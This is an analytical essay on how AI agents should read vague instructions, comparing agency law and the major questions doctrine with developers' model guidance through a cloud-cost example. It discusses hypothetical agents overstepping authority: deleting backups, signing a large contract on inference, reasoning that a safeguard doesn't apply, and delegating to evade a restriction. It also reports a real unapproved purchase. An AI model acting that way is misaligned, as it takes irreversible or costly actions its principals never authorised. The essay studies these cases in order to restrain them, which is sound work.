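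Kolt suggests that developers could train agents to be "humble", meaning uncertain about their principal's goals, which would make them more likely to ask about unclear instructions. A formal argument also supports this idea. Kolt also suggests that a duty of loyalty should govern the agent's discretion, but doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents will work. A fine may not deter a program, and people may struggle to monitor agents that work at superhuman speed and scale.

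Desai and Riedl think this overlooks what engineers can already do. An AI agent is software, so the systems it connects to can limit and log what it does. For instance, an agent can't buy anything online unless the seller's system accepts the order. Desai and Riedl also criticise Kolt for proposing broad principles where engineers need concrete specifications, and for neglecting the third parties an agent deals with. The second criticism is fair when applied to sellers and other contract partners, but less fair when applied to society at large, since Kolt thinks AI agents should serve its interests too.

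Desai and Riedl's approach would help in the cloud account. The company could give the agent a login that can't sign contracts or delete backups, and then its reading of "bill" would matter much less. But technical limits determine what an agent can do, not what its principal wants. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, who observed in 1983 that the purpose of delegating a power is narrower than the purposes it could be used for. A company that removed every permission the agent might misuse would also remove some that it needs, such as permission to shut down idle machines, which would also let it shut down the machine that runs the quarterly accounts.

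The two articles are closer on asking the user than their disagreements suggest. Desai and Riedl distinguish clarification, where the agent asks about the scope of its authority when it receives the instruction, from confirmation, where it asks for approval just before acting. OpenAI designed Operator, a web-browsing agent it released in January 2025, to ask for confirmation before any significant or irreversible action. Operator still bought a *Washington Post* reporter a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, without asking first. An agent that asked for confirmation at every step would avoid unapproved purchases but would probably frustrate its users.

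Desai and Riedl suggest that before taking any irreversible step, an agent should tell the user how it understands the task and why it plans to take that step, so that the user can correct a misunderstanding. This seems better than just asking for approval, because a busy manager who sees "Proceed with storage clean-up?" may well click yes without realising that the clean-up includes the backups.

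### When nobody answers

One objection is that an agent that always asks is useless. People delegate so that they can do something else, and Kolt acknowledges that requests for clarification burden the principal and can undermine the point of delegating. Developers feel this pressure too. AutoGPT, an early AI agent from 2023, needed the user's consent for certain actions, but its developers planned to relax this requirement as the project progressed.

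Under this position, an agent may still do whatever it reasonably believes the principal wants without asking, which covers most of the work. It can put its remaining questions in one message and deal with the temporary files while it waits. Some of those questions may still not be worth the interruption, depending on how much harm a wrong guess would do.

The problem is harder when the principal is unavailable. Desai and Riedl describe an office worker who hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. It must reach a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning, but the worker picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl conclude that the assistant probably had authority to do this, given the urgency, the lack of other directions and how commonly people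 use FedEx.

This reasoning extends fairly easily from a worker who is busy, as in this example, to one who can't be reached at all. Under the Restatement, agents should consider the situation in which the principal has placed them as well as the principal's words, and the principal's absence is part of that situation. The agent must still act reasonably, so it should do what it reasonably believes the principal would want done in the meantime. Sometimes that means acting before the principal can reply. Suppose that late on Thursday, with the manager on a long flight, the agent finds a faulty program that starts new machines every few minutes and is costing the company $2,000 an hour. The manager's message didn't mention this program, but almost any manager would want the agent to stop it, and someone can restart it in the morning.

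By the same reasoning, the agent has no authority to delete the backups. The manager's silence is no new evidence of what they want, and the backups will still be there on Monday. The three-year commitment can usually wait too. But if the provider's discount expired at midnight on Friday, the agent would have to let it lapse, unless the manager had said or done something that made it reasonable to think they would want to sign. Anyone who favours narrow latitude has to accept that the company might lose a good deal of money this way.

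## The case for requiring clear permission for large actions

A rule that tells an agent to ask when in doubt does not restrain an agent that feels sure. Suppose the agent has read a week of the manager's messages about hourly rates and has become convinced that the manager wants a three-year commitment. It sees nothing to ask about, so it signs. A clear-statement rule would forbid any large action that the manager had not clearly authorised, however sure the agent was, and even if permission was the more plausible reading of what the manager wrote. The model for this rule is the major questions doctrine, which American courts apply when a government agency claims an unusually large power.

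### Two questions for the court

*In Defense of the Major Questions Doctrine* (Capozzi, 2025) describes a two-step test. The court first asks whether the government agency is claiming a major power and, if so, whether Congress clearly granted it. Most agency actions do not claim a major power, so judges interpret the statutes behind them in the ordinary way.

When an agency claims a major power, a plausible reading of the statute is no longer enough. Robe explains in *Common Law Roots of the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) that, on the strict view of the doctrine, the agency must show that its reading is clearly correct, not just the best one. Robe quotes the law professor Thomas Merrill, who calls this "effectively a reverse-*Chevron* doctrine". *Chevron* required courts to accept an agency's plausible reading of an unclear statute, whereas the major questions doctrine requires them to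 reject it.

An early example is *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000), in which the FDA claimed the power to regulate tobacco. Congress had given it authority over "drugs", which the statute defined to include any non-food product meant to change the structure or function of the body. Nicotine fits that definition quite well, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the FDA. Congress had often debated tobacco and rejected proposals to put it under the FDA. The justices were confident that Congress would not have delegated a decision of such economic and political significance "in so cryptic a fashion".

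*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned a statute that let the EPA determine the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The EPA used this power to set limits that would push coal and gas plants either to cut their emissions or to subsidise cleaner plants. Six of the nine justices rejected the plan. They called the phrase vague and noted that the EPA had rarely used the provision, and never so ambitiously. Congress had also considered and rejected similar measures, and the plan took the EPA into energy policy, where other government agencies arguably knew more.

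*Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) concerned a 2003 law that lets the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" the rules of student aid programmes during a national emergency. The Biden administration relied on it during the COVID-19 pandemic to cancel about $430 billion of student loans. The Court, again by six to three, thought those words allowed only modest adjustments. Capozzi lists the Court's reasons for treating the question as major. No Secretary had claimed a power of this size under the law before, the public and Congress were fiercely debating debt relief, and the amount was about ten times what had triggered the doctrine in a 2021 case about an eviction ban.

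The government had a textual argument in all three cases. Justice Gorsuch later wrote that its textual arguments were strong in several major questions cases, including those about tobacco and power plants. If he is right, the doctrine sometimes defeats the reading a court would otherwise have adopted, which makes it a clear-statement rule.

### The tariff case

In *Learning Resources*, decided on 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The Act allows a President who declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat to block foreign property, "regulate" its importation, or take certain other steps against it. President Trump declared one emergency over illegal drugs and another over trade deficits, and imposed tariffs to deal with both. Most goods from Canada and Mexico faced a 25% duty, and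 imports from all trading partners faced at least 10%. Less than a week after introducing the trade-deficit tariffs, the President raised the rate on Chinese goods from 34% to 84%, and the next day to 125%. The drug tariffs brought the total on most Chinese goods to 145%.

Several small businesses and twelve states sued. The government argued that a power to regulate imports includes a power to tax them. The Court held that it does not, by six votes to three. The six agreed that the ordinary meaning of the Act's words did not give the President that power. The Act lists nine things a President may do and mentions neither tariffs nor duties. The government couldn't identify any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax.

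Only three of the six justices in the majority, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, joined the part of the opinion that applied the major questions doctrine. The other three thought ordinary interpretation settled the case. The three dissenters accepted the doctrine but thought the Act was clear enough to satisfy it, and they would have made an exception for foreign affairs anyway. The decision therefore supports a clear-statement rule less strongly than it would if all six had relied on the doctrine.

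Writing for the three, Roberts noted that when Congress had delegated its tariff power in the past, it had used explicit words such as "duty" and set strict limits. One statute, for example, allows a temporary surcharge of up to 15% for 150 days. No President had used the 1977 Act to impose any tariff in its first half-century. The government had cited projections that the tariffs would reduce the national deficit by $4 trillion, and had said that international agreements reached in reliance on them could be worth $15 trillion. The government offered these figures to support its case, but Roberts took their size as a reason to doubt that Congress had delegated the power in two vague words.

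An AI agent would run into the same difficulty if it defended the three-year commitment by stressing how much money was at stake. A larger saving probably means a larger contract, which a manager is less likely to leave to an agent in a one-line message.

All six justices in the majority also rejected the government's argument that because the Act lets a President prohibit imports altogether, it also lets him take the milder step of taxing them. An AI agent might well find that argument attractive. The justices reasoned that a tariff differs in kind from a prohibition because it raises money from domestic importers, and nothing else in the Act does that. The cloud account is a close parallel. The manager's message plainly covers shutting down machines that nobody uses, which is the most drastic thing one can do to a machine. That permission doesn't extend to signing a contract to pay less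 for the machines, which sounds milder but creates a debt.

### Older rules for human agents

Critics say that the justices recently invented the doctrine. In his concurrence in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision, Gorsuch answers that courts have long demanded clear authority from anyone who claims an extraordinary delegated power. He draws much of his evidence from private agency law and argues that Congress is the principal and executive officials are its agents in matters of legislative power.

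In the English case *Attwood v. Munnings* (1827), a man had given an agent power to act "generally for him and in his name" and to do whatever his affairs required. The court held that the agent still had no authority to accept certain debts for him, because the document granting the agent's powers did not expressly include accepting debts. In *Hawtayne v. Bourne* (1841), the manager of a mine borrowed money on the owner's credit to deal with a sudden emergency. The court held that power to manage a mine did not include power to borrow for it, even out of necessity. In 1870, an American court ruled that an agent authorized to sell casks of whiskey could not give the buyer a warranty against their later seizure.

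In *Entick v. Carrington* (1765), the English Secretary of State had issued a warrant to seize an author's papers during an investigation for seditious libel, and Lord Camden held the seizure unlawful. According to one report of the case, he said that the law behind a power should be "clear in proportion as the power is exorbitant". This sliding scale differs slightly from the modern doctrine, which sorts powers into major and ordinary ones and demands clarity only for the major ones. The sliding scale may suit an AI agent better, because the agent's possible actions range from shutting down one idle machine to closing the whole account, with no obvious break in between.

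Gorsuch argues that courts did this to protect the principal. People who delegate use broad language because they can't foresee everything, and an agent can then exploit that language for its own benefit. This reasoning applies to AI agents more easily than Gorsuch's constitutional argument does. He ultimately bases the doctrine on Article I, which gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and no comparable rule reserves decisions about contracts or backups to a manager.

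Robe finds two rules in the private law. The first applied to formal written documents such as powers of attorney. An agent had the powers that the document expressly granted, which Robe calls principal powers, and any incidental powers necessary to carry them out. An incidental power had to be less important than the principal power it served. It counted as necessary if the principal power would be useless or badly impaired without it, or if the two customarily went together.

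The second rule covered what courts called dangerous powers. The standard example is borrowing money, because it can leave the principal with ruinous debts. Robe also lists giving away the principal's assets and conceding a lawsuit on the principal's behalf. Courts would not infer such a power merely because it was useful for the job. It had to be granted expressly or be "practically indispensable" to the agent's duties, as New York's highest court put it in 1887. In 1815, the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that an agent with authority to buy and sell goods could not empower sub-agents to buy on credit. One reason was that this would put the company's whole interest in the hands of many inferior agents. The same worry may arise when an AI agent hands parts of a task to other AI agents.

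Robe argues that American courts carried these ideas from private agency law into public law through Dillon's Rule, named after a nineteenth-century judge. Under the rule, a town had only the powers its state had expressly granted, those fairly implied in them, and those indispensable to its purposes. Courts resolved any reasonable doubt against the town. Robe's main evidence for the rule's origin is that its wording is so similar to that of private agency law. Scholars may dispute that history, but a manager deciding how an AI agent should behave only needs to know whether the reasons behind the old rules still apply.

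The reason for the first rule mostly doesn't apply to AI agents. Courts read a power of attorney strictly because its formality suggested that someone had drafted it carefully and included everything the principal intended. A manager who types "Get our cloud bill down by Friday" has done neither, and the modern test of actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably understood. The second rule exists because an agent can harm the principal, which is true however carefully the instruction was written. If anything, inferring a dangerous power is riskier when the message is hasty.

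### Permission given by accident

In *The Major Questions Doctrine*, Ray (2024), who once headed the White House office that reviews regulations, defends the doctrine as good policy and leaves aside whether it is a sound way to read statutes. Ray wrote the essay for readers who want Congress to be able to give government agencies broad powers, though Ray is not one of them. Ray argues that even these readers should want Congress to know what it is giving away. With broad wording, Congress can delegate easily, but it can also hand over powers that none of its members had in mind and few would have agreed to.

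Courts or Congress could prevent such accidents in other ways. Courts could refuse to enforce vague delegations at all, or could require a clear statement for every power, however small. Congress could list every action it does not mean to permit. Ray thinks the drawbacks of each would be too great. Listing every such action is probably impossible, since Congress would have to foresee a vast number that no agency would ever have tried. A rule limited to major questions leaves most delegations alone and lets courts deal with the few large claims that come up.

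The manager has the same choice. Listing every forbidden action would take longer than fixing the cloud bill, and the list would still miss something. If the agent has a standing rule against taking large actions without clear permission, the manager can keep writing short messages without accidentally authorising it to delete the backups.

Ray also argues that government agencies often have reasons not to stretch a statute. They depend on Congress for money, their lawyers want to keep the trust of the courts, and many of their staff care about the agency's original mission. Presidents have fewer of these reasons, and voters hold them responsible for nearly everything that goes wrong. A President who can't get a new law therefore has a strong incentive to find the power in an old one. Ray doesn't discuss AI agents, but the agent in the cloud account resembles a President in one respect, because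 it has a single result to deliver by Friday and may have no reputation, budget or colleagues to lose. Good training could supply some of the missing restraint, but a principal can't easily check that it has.

Ray argues that even if presidential ambition is the danger, courts shouldn't limit the doctrine to decisions that a President was behind, because officials would hide the President's involvement. A rule's effects on the country are hard to hide. Similarly, a rule for AI agents could depend on something both the agent and its manager can see, such as the cost of a contract. The manager can't see whether the agent feels unsure or suspects itself of overreaching, and the agent may misjudge this too.

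### A rule for AI agents

These arguments concern governments and human agents, so they must be adapted for AI agents. The adapted rule needs to specify which actions require clear permission, how clear that permission must be, and what the agent should do when it isn't clear enough.

The requirement applies to large actions, judged by cost, irreversibility, novelty and effect on others. Three of these have close counterparts in the major questions cases, where courts looked at the money involved, whether anyone had used the power in that way before, and how many people it would affect. Irreversibility matters less in those cases than in the old law of dangerous powers, where courts worried about losses from which the principal might not recover. Size is relative to the task, so a $500 purchase could be large for an agent asked to order lunch.

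Gorsuch's concurrence in the U.S. Supreme Court's tariff decision helps show how clear permission must be. He writes that the doctrine does not require particular words. "Tariff", "duty", "tax on imported goods" or any similarly clear phrase would have authorised the tariffs. General language would not, however broad, and *Attwood* suggests that even "do whatever you think necessary" may fall short. A manager who wants the agent to sign a three-year commitment can therefore say so in any words that identify the kind of action. Permission can also be implied when the task is impossible without the action. If the manager writes "Put us on the provider's three-year plan", and nobody can join the plan without signing a contract, the agent may sign.

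An action can also exceed a permission by its scale. Gorsuch describes an 1857 Alabama case about a town whose charter expressly let it license liquor sales. The town set the fee at $1,000, which in effect banned the sales, and the court held that the charter had not granted a power to prohibit them. Similarly, permission to "clear out old backups" would not cover deleting everything more than a week old.

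When permission for a large action is unclear, the agent by default stops and asks about that action, but it can carry on with everything else. It treats silence as a refusal, much as Dillon's Rule resolved doubts about a town's powers against the town. The agent has to apply the rule to itself before acting, because nobody can undo the deletion of a backup the way a court can set aside a government agency's action.

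The three-year commitment clearly triggers the rule. Suppose the company now pays $20,000 a month and the commitment would reduce this to an average of $14,000. Over three years the company would save $216,000 if it kept using the same machines, but it would owe $504,000 whether it used them or not. This is very close to borrowing money, the oldest of the dangerous powers. The agent doesn't sign, because the message doesn't mention contracts and signing one isn't indispensable to lowering the bill when the agent can find other savings.

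The answer under the clear-statement rule is the same even if the manager has spent the past week comparing the prices of such commitments. Someone who favours wide latitude might let the agent sign on that evidence, and under private agency law the agent might reasonably believe that the manager had consented. Under the clear-statement rule, the agent will sometimes hold back from what the manager wanted, but it will not commit the company to half a million dollars based on a reasonable inference from a week of complaints.

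The backup example shows why an agent needs the rule for dangerous powers as well as the rule for incidental ones. Companies sometimes delete old backups to save money, so an agent could argue that deleting them customarily goes with cutting a storage bill, and that might be enough for an incidental power. But the deletion would be permanent and, like a gift of the principal's assets, would leave the company with nothing to recover. It could also hurt customers who have no say in the matter. The agent should leave the backups alone until the manager names them as something to delete.

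Caputo has already applied the major questions doctrine to AI, though to the governance of AI rather than to a user's instructions. The paper starts from two limits on Congress, which must give a government agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its work instead of a bare grant of authority, and must be extremely explicit when it delegates a major question. Caputo suggests similar limits for AI governance. Humans might keep the design of critical risk thresholds and of rules for autonomous weapons to themselves, or let AI systems work on them only under close instruction and oversight. An AI system could decide how a company divides up its red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find flaws), but a human would have to approve "huge shifts".

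Caputo calls this analysis preliminary and doesn't define a huge shift, but the two limits could work together in the cloud account. If the manager adds "cut waste, but don't affect customers", the agent has a principle to guide dozens of small choices about machines and files. It still has no permission to sign the commitment, even though signing wouldn't affect customers. Clear permission doesn't have to be in the original message. As Caputo's sign-off shows, a manager can give it when the question comes up.

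### Emergencies

An agent that has to wait for permission may miss the chance to prevent a loss. The government raised a similar objection in *Learning Resources*. It argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes, and it had already argued in *Biden v. Nebraska* that the whole point of such a statute is to let officials respond to what nobody foresaw. Roberts and the two justices who joined him on this part rejected the exception. They quoted a justice who had warned in 1952 that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". According to the U.S. Supreme Court opinion, dozens of emergencies under the 1977 Act are still in force, including the first, declared more than four decades ago over the Iranian hostage crisis.

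The same thing could happen with an AI agent. If the rule has an exception for emergencies, an agent under pressure to finish will tend to see emergencies, just as an agent that gains from ambiguity will tend to find instructions unclear. Other people could also get around the rule by creating urgency. A cloud provider that wants a signature can offer a discount that expires at midnight, and fraudsters tell their victims to act immediately.

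Much of what an agent needs to do in a hurry isn't a large action. Stopping the faulty program that keeps starting new machines, for example, is easy to reverse, so it needs no special permission. For large actions that may be urgent, the manager can give clear permission in advance, as Congress has done for tariffs, with caps and time limits. A manager could write, "If you think someone has broken into the account, cut off outside access and phone me."

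Suppose the manager has written no such message, and late at night the agent sees an intruder copying customer records and can't reach the manager by phone. The agent can stop the copying only by taking the company's online shop down until morning, which would lose the company a night's orders and leave customers stranded. That is a large action, and *Hawtayne* suggests that necessity gives an agent no extra authority. The exception for indispensable powers helps an agent appointed to guard the account, because shutting out intruders is its job, but not an agent whose only task is to cut the bill. A strict rule would stop the cost-cutting agent from acting, even though almost any manager would want it to.

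Supporters could add a narrow exception for temporary measures that only stop a loss, though they would then be relying on the agent's judgment about which measures qualify. Or they could accept occasional overnight losses in exchange for a rule that outsiders can't talk the agent out of. Ray leaves the equivalent question about government open. He acknowledges that the doctrine may keep officials from acting swiftly and vigorously, but does not try to weigh that loss against the benefits.

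### A principal who can answer

Critics of the doctrine more often complain that Congress seldom gives the clear permission that courts demand. Justice Kagan, dissenting in *West Virginia*, argued that members of Congress often don't know enough to regulate a subject sensibly and can't keep a scheme working as circumstances change, so they delegate. Even Capozzi, who defends the doctrine, says that past Congresses could rarely foresee new problems well enough to authorise specific solutions. A court that asks for clear words in a statute from 1970 is therefore likely to stop the government agency from acting until Congress passes a new law. After the FDA lost *Brown & Williamson* in 2000, it waited until 2009 for Congress to give it power over tobacco.

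In government, the greatest drawback of requiring clear permission is delay, which nearly disappears when an AI agent can ask one person. In the U.S. Supreme Court's tariff case, Gorsuch grants that legislating "can be hard and take time", but he regards the delay as deliberate, because it forces representatives to discuss a measure and compromise. Delay serves no such purpose when an agent asks a manager for permission. The manager can read "May I sign a three-year commitment for $504,000?" and answer within a minute. An agent working overnight may have to wait until morning, but that is still much faster than waiting for legislation.

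This also addresses the worry that the rule wastes expertise. When that worry is raised about government agencies, Capozzi replies that their experts can use what they know to persuade Congress. That may take years of hearings, but an AI agent can include its usage figures when it asks for permission, and the manager will probably say yes if the commitment is a good idea.

But the rule's benefit may be smaller for AI agents too. Gorsuch thinks courts must be especially careful with Congress because it can rarely take a power back. Once a court reads a doubtful statute in the President's favour, the President can veto any bill to reverse that reading, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. A private principal, as Gorsuch points out, can withdraw the agent's authority. The manager can write "Never sign contracts for us", and the agent can't veto that instruction.

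But withdrawing authority only prevents future mistakes. It would stop the agent from signing a second contract, but the company would still be bound by the first, and the deleted backups would still be gone. So the difference between Congress and a manager matters most when an action can be reversed. If an agent tries an unfamiliar way of scheduling the company's machines, the manager can change it back and tell the agent not to do it again, so a strict rule prevents little harm. If the first mistake is permanent, correction comes too late. A clear-statement rule for AI agents should therefore give more weight to irreversibility than courts have in the major questions cases, and less weight to whether an action is new.

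## The case for judging large actions in context, without a special rule

A clear-statement rule sometimes makes an agent disregard good evidence of what its manager wants. Supporters of contextual reading think the agent should use that evidence. They agree that an action's size matters, because people seldom authorize a large action in a vague one-line message. But a sensible reader already weighs size along with the other clues to what the message means, so a separate rule for large actions would count it twice.

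Justices Barrett and Kagan have each defended a version of this view, though they disagree about how to read broad words.

### The clerk and the babysitter

Barrett set out her version in a concurrence in *Biden v. Nebraska*, the student loan case. She joined the majority opinion in full and thought ordinary interpretation was enough to defeat the loan plan, but she wrote separately because critics had accused the Court of inconsistency. Most of the justices who apply the major questions doctrine are textualists, who look for the meaning a reasonable reader would find in a statute's words, and a textualist has trouble defending a rule that makes judges pass over the best reading. Barrett took the charge seriously and answered that the doctrine, properly understood, helps judges find the best reading. It "situates text in context", a phrase quoted in *Justice Barrett's Concurrence in Biden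 V Nebraska* (Duncan, 2023).

Barrett illustrated this with a grocer who sends a clerk to the orchard to buy apples for the store. The instruction states no limit. But if the grocer usually keeps 200 apples on hand, the clerk has no authority to buy 1,000, because, as KTVZ quotes her, the grocer "would have spoken more directly" about such an unusual purchase. This reasoning applies to purchases of any size, including one like this that is not a major question, so the clerk never has to decide whether a purchase is large enough to trigger a special rule.

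Her better-known example is about a babysitter. A parent who is leaving for the weekend hands over a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter drives the children to an amusement park, where they spend two days on the rides and a night in a hotel. Barrett thought the trip might fit the literal words but probably not a reasonable understanding of them. In the ordinary course, the parent would have meant something like ice cream or a film. She then listed facts that could change the answer:

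- The parent had left tickets to the amusement park on the counter.
- The parent had shown the babysitter where the suitcases were, in case she took the children somewhere overnight.
- The parent had mentioned a budget of $2,000 for the weekend's entertainment.
- The babysitter had taken the children on trips like this before.
- The babysitter was their grandparent.

Under a strict clear-statement rule, probably none of these would count as permission, except perhaps the tickets. The parent didn't communicate the last two that weekend. The Volokh Conspiracy blog post *Major Questions Or Lax Parents?* asks readers whether they would let a babysitter take such a trip "without express authorization". Barrett's question is slightly different, because on her account a grandparent who regularly takes the children on such trips may not need express authorization.

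Barrett's argument depends on a factual premise, which Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes as an empirical claim that people don't let their agents do high-stakes things without saying so clearly. Researchers have since tested her babysitter example in a survey. If the premise is wrong, her version of the doctrine loses its support, but a rule meant to protect the principal could survive. Other critics doubt that the doctrine comes from textualism. Shugerman (2023) finds Barrett's explanation so unpersuasive that it counts as evidence against her, and thinks Chief Justice Roberts's majority opinion in the loan case instead implied an argument from Congress's purposes.

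### Barrett's reply to Gorsuch

No other justice joined Barrett's 2023 concurrence. But Roberts quoted it in *Learning Resources*, the tariff case, in the part of his opinion that Barrett and Gorsuch joined. He used it to support the idea that a reasonable interpreter wouldn't expect Congress to "pawn" a "big-time policy call" off on another branch.

Gorsuch criticised her explanation in his own concurrence in that case. He doubted that common sense about delegation could account for the Court's decisions, because the government had strong textual arguments in several of them. Barrett answered in a short opinion that he was attacking a straw man, since she had never claimed that common sense alone explained every case. She counts the Constitution as part of the context. It gives legislative power to Congress, so in her view an informed reader starts out expecting Congress to make the most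 important policy decisions itself.

Both justices therefore rely on the Constitution, but Gorsuch treats it as a reason to protect Congress by demanding clear words, while Barrett treats it as part of what a reader knows when working out what Congress meant. On Barrett's approach, other evidence can outweigh it.

A company's internal rules can serve the same purpose for an AI agent. Suppose a written policy allows only the finance director to approve contracts above $50,000. Then the manager's message almost certainly didn't cover the three-year commitment, because the manager couldn't have signed it alone either. If the agent finds the finance director's written approval for this contract, the policy no longer counts against signing, but the agent still needs some reason to think the manager wants it to be the one who signs.

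### Kagan on broad words

Kagan gives less weight to size than Barrett does. In her dissent in *West Virginia v. EPA*, she objected to the majority calling "best system of emission reduction" vague. She argued that the phrase was broad, and that a broad phrase can still be perfectly clear. Congress had chosen a broad word, "system", and set limits on it, such as a duty to consider costs. Legislators delegate partly because they can't foresee every problem, so if courts read broad words narrowly whenever the problem turns out to be big, the delegation fails when Congress most needs it.

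Kagan did think context mattered. In her account of the earlier cases, two things had made the Court suspicious. The agency was working far outside its usual field, where it had no expertise, and its action would have conflicted with other laws Congress had passed. In the tobacco case, for instance, the FDA's statute would have required it to ban cigarettes because it could not find them safe, but Congress had passed several laws that assumed they would stay on sale. Kagan saw no such conflict in the power plant case, and limiting pollution from power plants is the EPA's job.

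Kagan's two warning signs are useful for the cloud account. Deleting customer backups takes an agent that is supposed to cut costs into decisions about data protection, and it may defeat whatever plan the company has for recovering from a failure. Signing a commitment is much closer to the agent's task, so on Kagan's approach much depends on how broad that task is. "Get our cloud bill down by Friday" sets a small job with a short deadline. Suppose the manager had instead written, "You're in charge of cloud spending this year. Do whatever it takes to keep it under $200,000." The commitment would cut the company's annual spending from $240,000 to $168,000. Kagan's reasoning suggests that a broad instruction for a broad task covers an ordinary cost-cutting tool like a purchase commitment, although "whatever it takes" would not be enough under a strict clear-statement rule.

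In *Learning Resources*, Kagan voted against a broad reading, using only the ordinary tools of interpretation. The emergency powers Act combines nine verbs, such as "block" and "regulate", with eleven objects, such as "importation" and "transfer", for 99 possible actions. Kagan pointed out that, leaving aside the disputed power to "regulate" "importation", none of the other 98 raises revenue. The U.S. Supreme Court majority also relied on the fact that the Act lets the President regulate exports as well as imports. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so if "regulate" included taxing, part of the Act would be unconstitutional.

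Context can also widen a power. In a 1976 case about a different trade statute, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a President to charge fees on imported oil, although the provision he used didn't mention them. The six justices in the majority in the later case explained that the statute in the 1976 case gave the President sweeping discretion and that a neighbouring provision referred to duties, which made it natural to read the power as including them.

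Gorsuch thought Kagan had been inconsistent. She had accepted broad language as enough for the EPA's plan, and later for the cancellation of student loans, but when a President relied on the broad word "regulate", she looked for something more specific. Gorsuch saw this as the major questions doctrine under another name. Kagan replied that she had used the same method each time and wasn't a convert to the doctrine.

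Her defence is plausible, because the statutes do differ. "System" is a general word in a provision written to control pollution, while "regulate" appears in a list of powers that don't otherwise involve raising money. But Gorsuch's criticism shows how hard it is for an outsider to tell whether a contextual reader has applied one method to two texts or has let the result guide the method. A manager will face the same difficulty in working out why an AI agent signed one contract and not another.

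### Where the answers differ

In the original cloud example, contextual reading and the clear-statement rule lead to the same result. The manager has sent one line and nothing suggests an interest in long contracts, so the agent leaves both the commitment and the backups alone.

The example could also include facts like those on Barrett's list. A year ago the manager sent an almost identical message. In response, the agent signed a one-year commitment for $150,000, and the manager thanked it. This spring the manager asked the finance department to set aside $510,000 for a three-year commitment, and the department agreed. The provider's written offer of $504,000 expires on Friday, which is also the deadline in the manager's message.

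A contextual reader would conclude that "get our cloud bill down by Friday" very probably includes signing this contract. The agent has done something similar before, the money is budgeted, and the contract would explain the deadline. The clear-statement rule would still bar the agent from signing, because the budget shows that the manager was thinking about a commitment, but the manager never told the agent to make one.

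If the agent can reach the manager, the disagreement matters little, because asking takes about a minute. A contextual reader could reasonably ask too, since strong evidence is sometimes wrong. The disagreement becomes serious if the manager is on a long flight until Saturday. Signing then risks binding the company to a plan the manager dropped on Wednesday, while waiting may lose the company the $216,000 it would have saved over three years.

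This example also shows that size can matter in two ways. Barrett uses it as evidence of what the speaker meant. It also affects how much harm a mistake would do, and therefore how sure the agent should be before it acts. Suppose, as a worst case, that an unwanted commitment would waste the full $504,000, while refusing a wanted one would lose $216,000. With p as the probability that the manager wants the contract, signing has the better expected result only if

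216,000 × p > 504,000 × (1 − p),

which means that p must be above 0.7. An agent that thinks the manager would probably say yes, at 60%, should therefore not sign. Contextual reading needs this second step to be safe, and the babysitter example doesn't supply it. With the step included, contextual reading is stricter than "do what the principal most likely meant", although enough evidence can still satisfy it without explicit permission.

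### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents about how they want their models to behave. On open-ended instructions, both companies rely mostly on judgment.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (21 January 2026) asks Claude models to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to attend to the person's underlying goals and unstated standards. It also asks them to act as a conscientious professional would, which includes staying within the scope of what they have been asked and authorised to do. Those provisions would support leaving the backups alone, but they don't give the agent a test for where its authority ends.

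The guidance on long autonomous tasks is more specific. Anthropic acknowledges that stopping for human input can waste a lot of time, and wants Claude to look for ways to avoid this, such as asking someone a question while continuing to work, or making its choices clear and reversible. It asks for special caution before potentially destructive actions, because a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before one, but it doesn't require Claude to stop every time.

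In the part on safety, Anthropic also tells Claude not to take high-stakes autonomous actions that its principals have prohibited or "would prohibit if asked". A clear-statement rule would treat silence as a refusal, whereas Anthropic has Claude predict the answer and rule the action out if it predicts a refusal. The company also warns Claude against motivated reasoning towards conclusions that would let it finish a task, especially the conclusion that a safeguard or boundary doesn't apply. This addresses the worry that an agent will find ambiguity wherever it is convenient, though it relies on the agent to notice its own bias.

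Anthropic does use some fixed rules. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the constitution contains hard constraints, such as a ban on helping to make bioweapons. These constraints cover catastrophic or plainly abhorrent acts, not ordinary contracts or a company's old backups.

In the 27 October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) warned of an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant was supposed to identify which actions depended on its assumptions about the user's goals and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, describes agents as filling in missing details on their own while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

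The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to use good judgment where their instructions don't address a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that rejects both following instructions only literally, which fails in cases users didn't anticipate, and acting as a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, which replaces that person's judgment with the model's own. GPT, as OpenAI now calls the model in the Spec, may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made.

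OpenAI's main concern in that passage is paternalism, such as an assistant that refuses to send an angry email because the user might regret it. But the passage is also relevant to the three-year commitment. If the agent infers from the budget and last year's contract that the manager meant to include a commitment, that is ordinary interpretation. If it thinks only that the manager would agree to one after seeing the figures, it has good reason to show the manager the figures but no authority to sign.

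As Mowshowitz summarises the Spec, GPT should also cover both readings of an ambiguous request where it can, check with people who might not endorse their request on reflection, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed. It may not get round a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly, so an agent that may not sign contracts can't have another agent sign for it.

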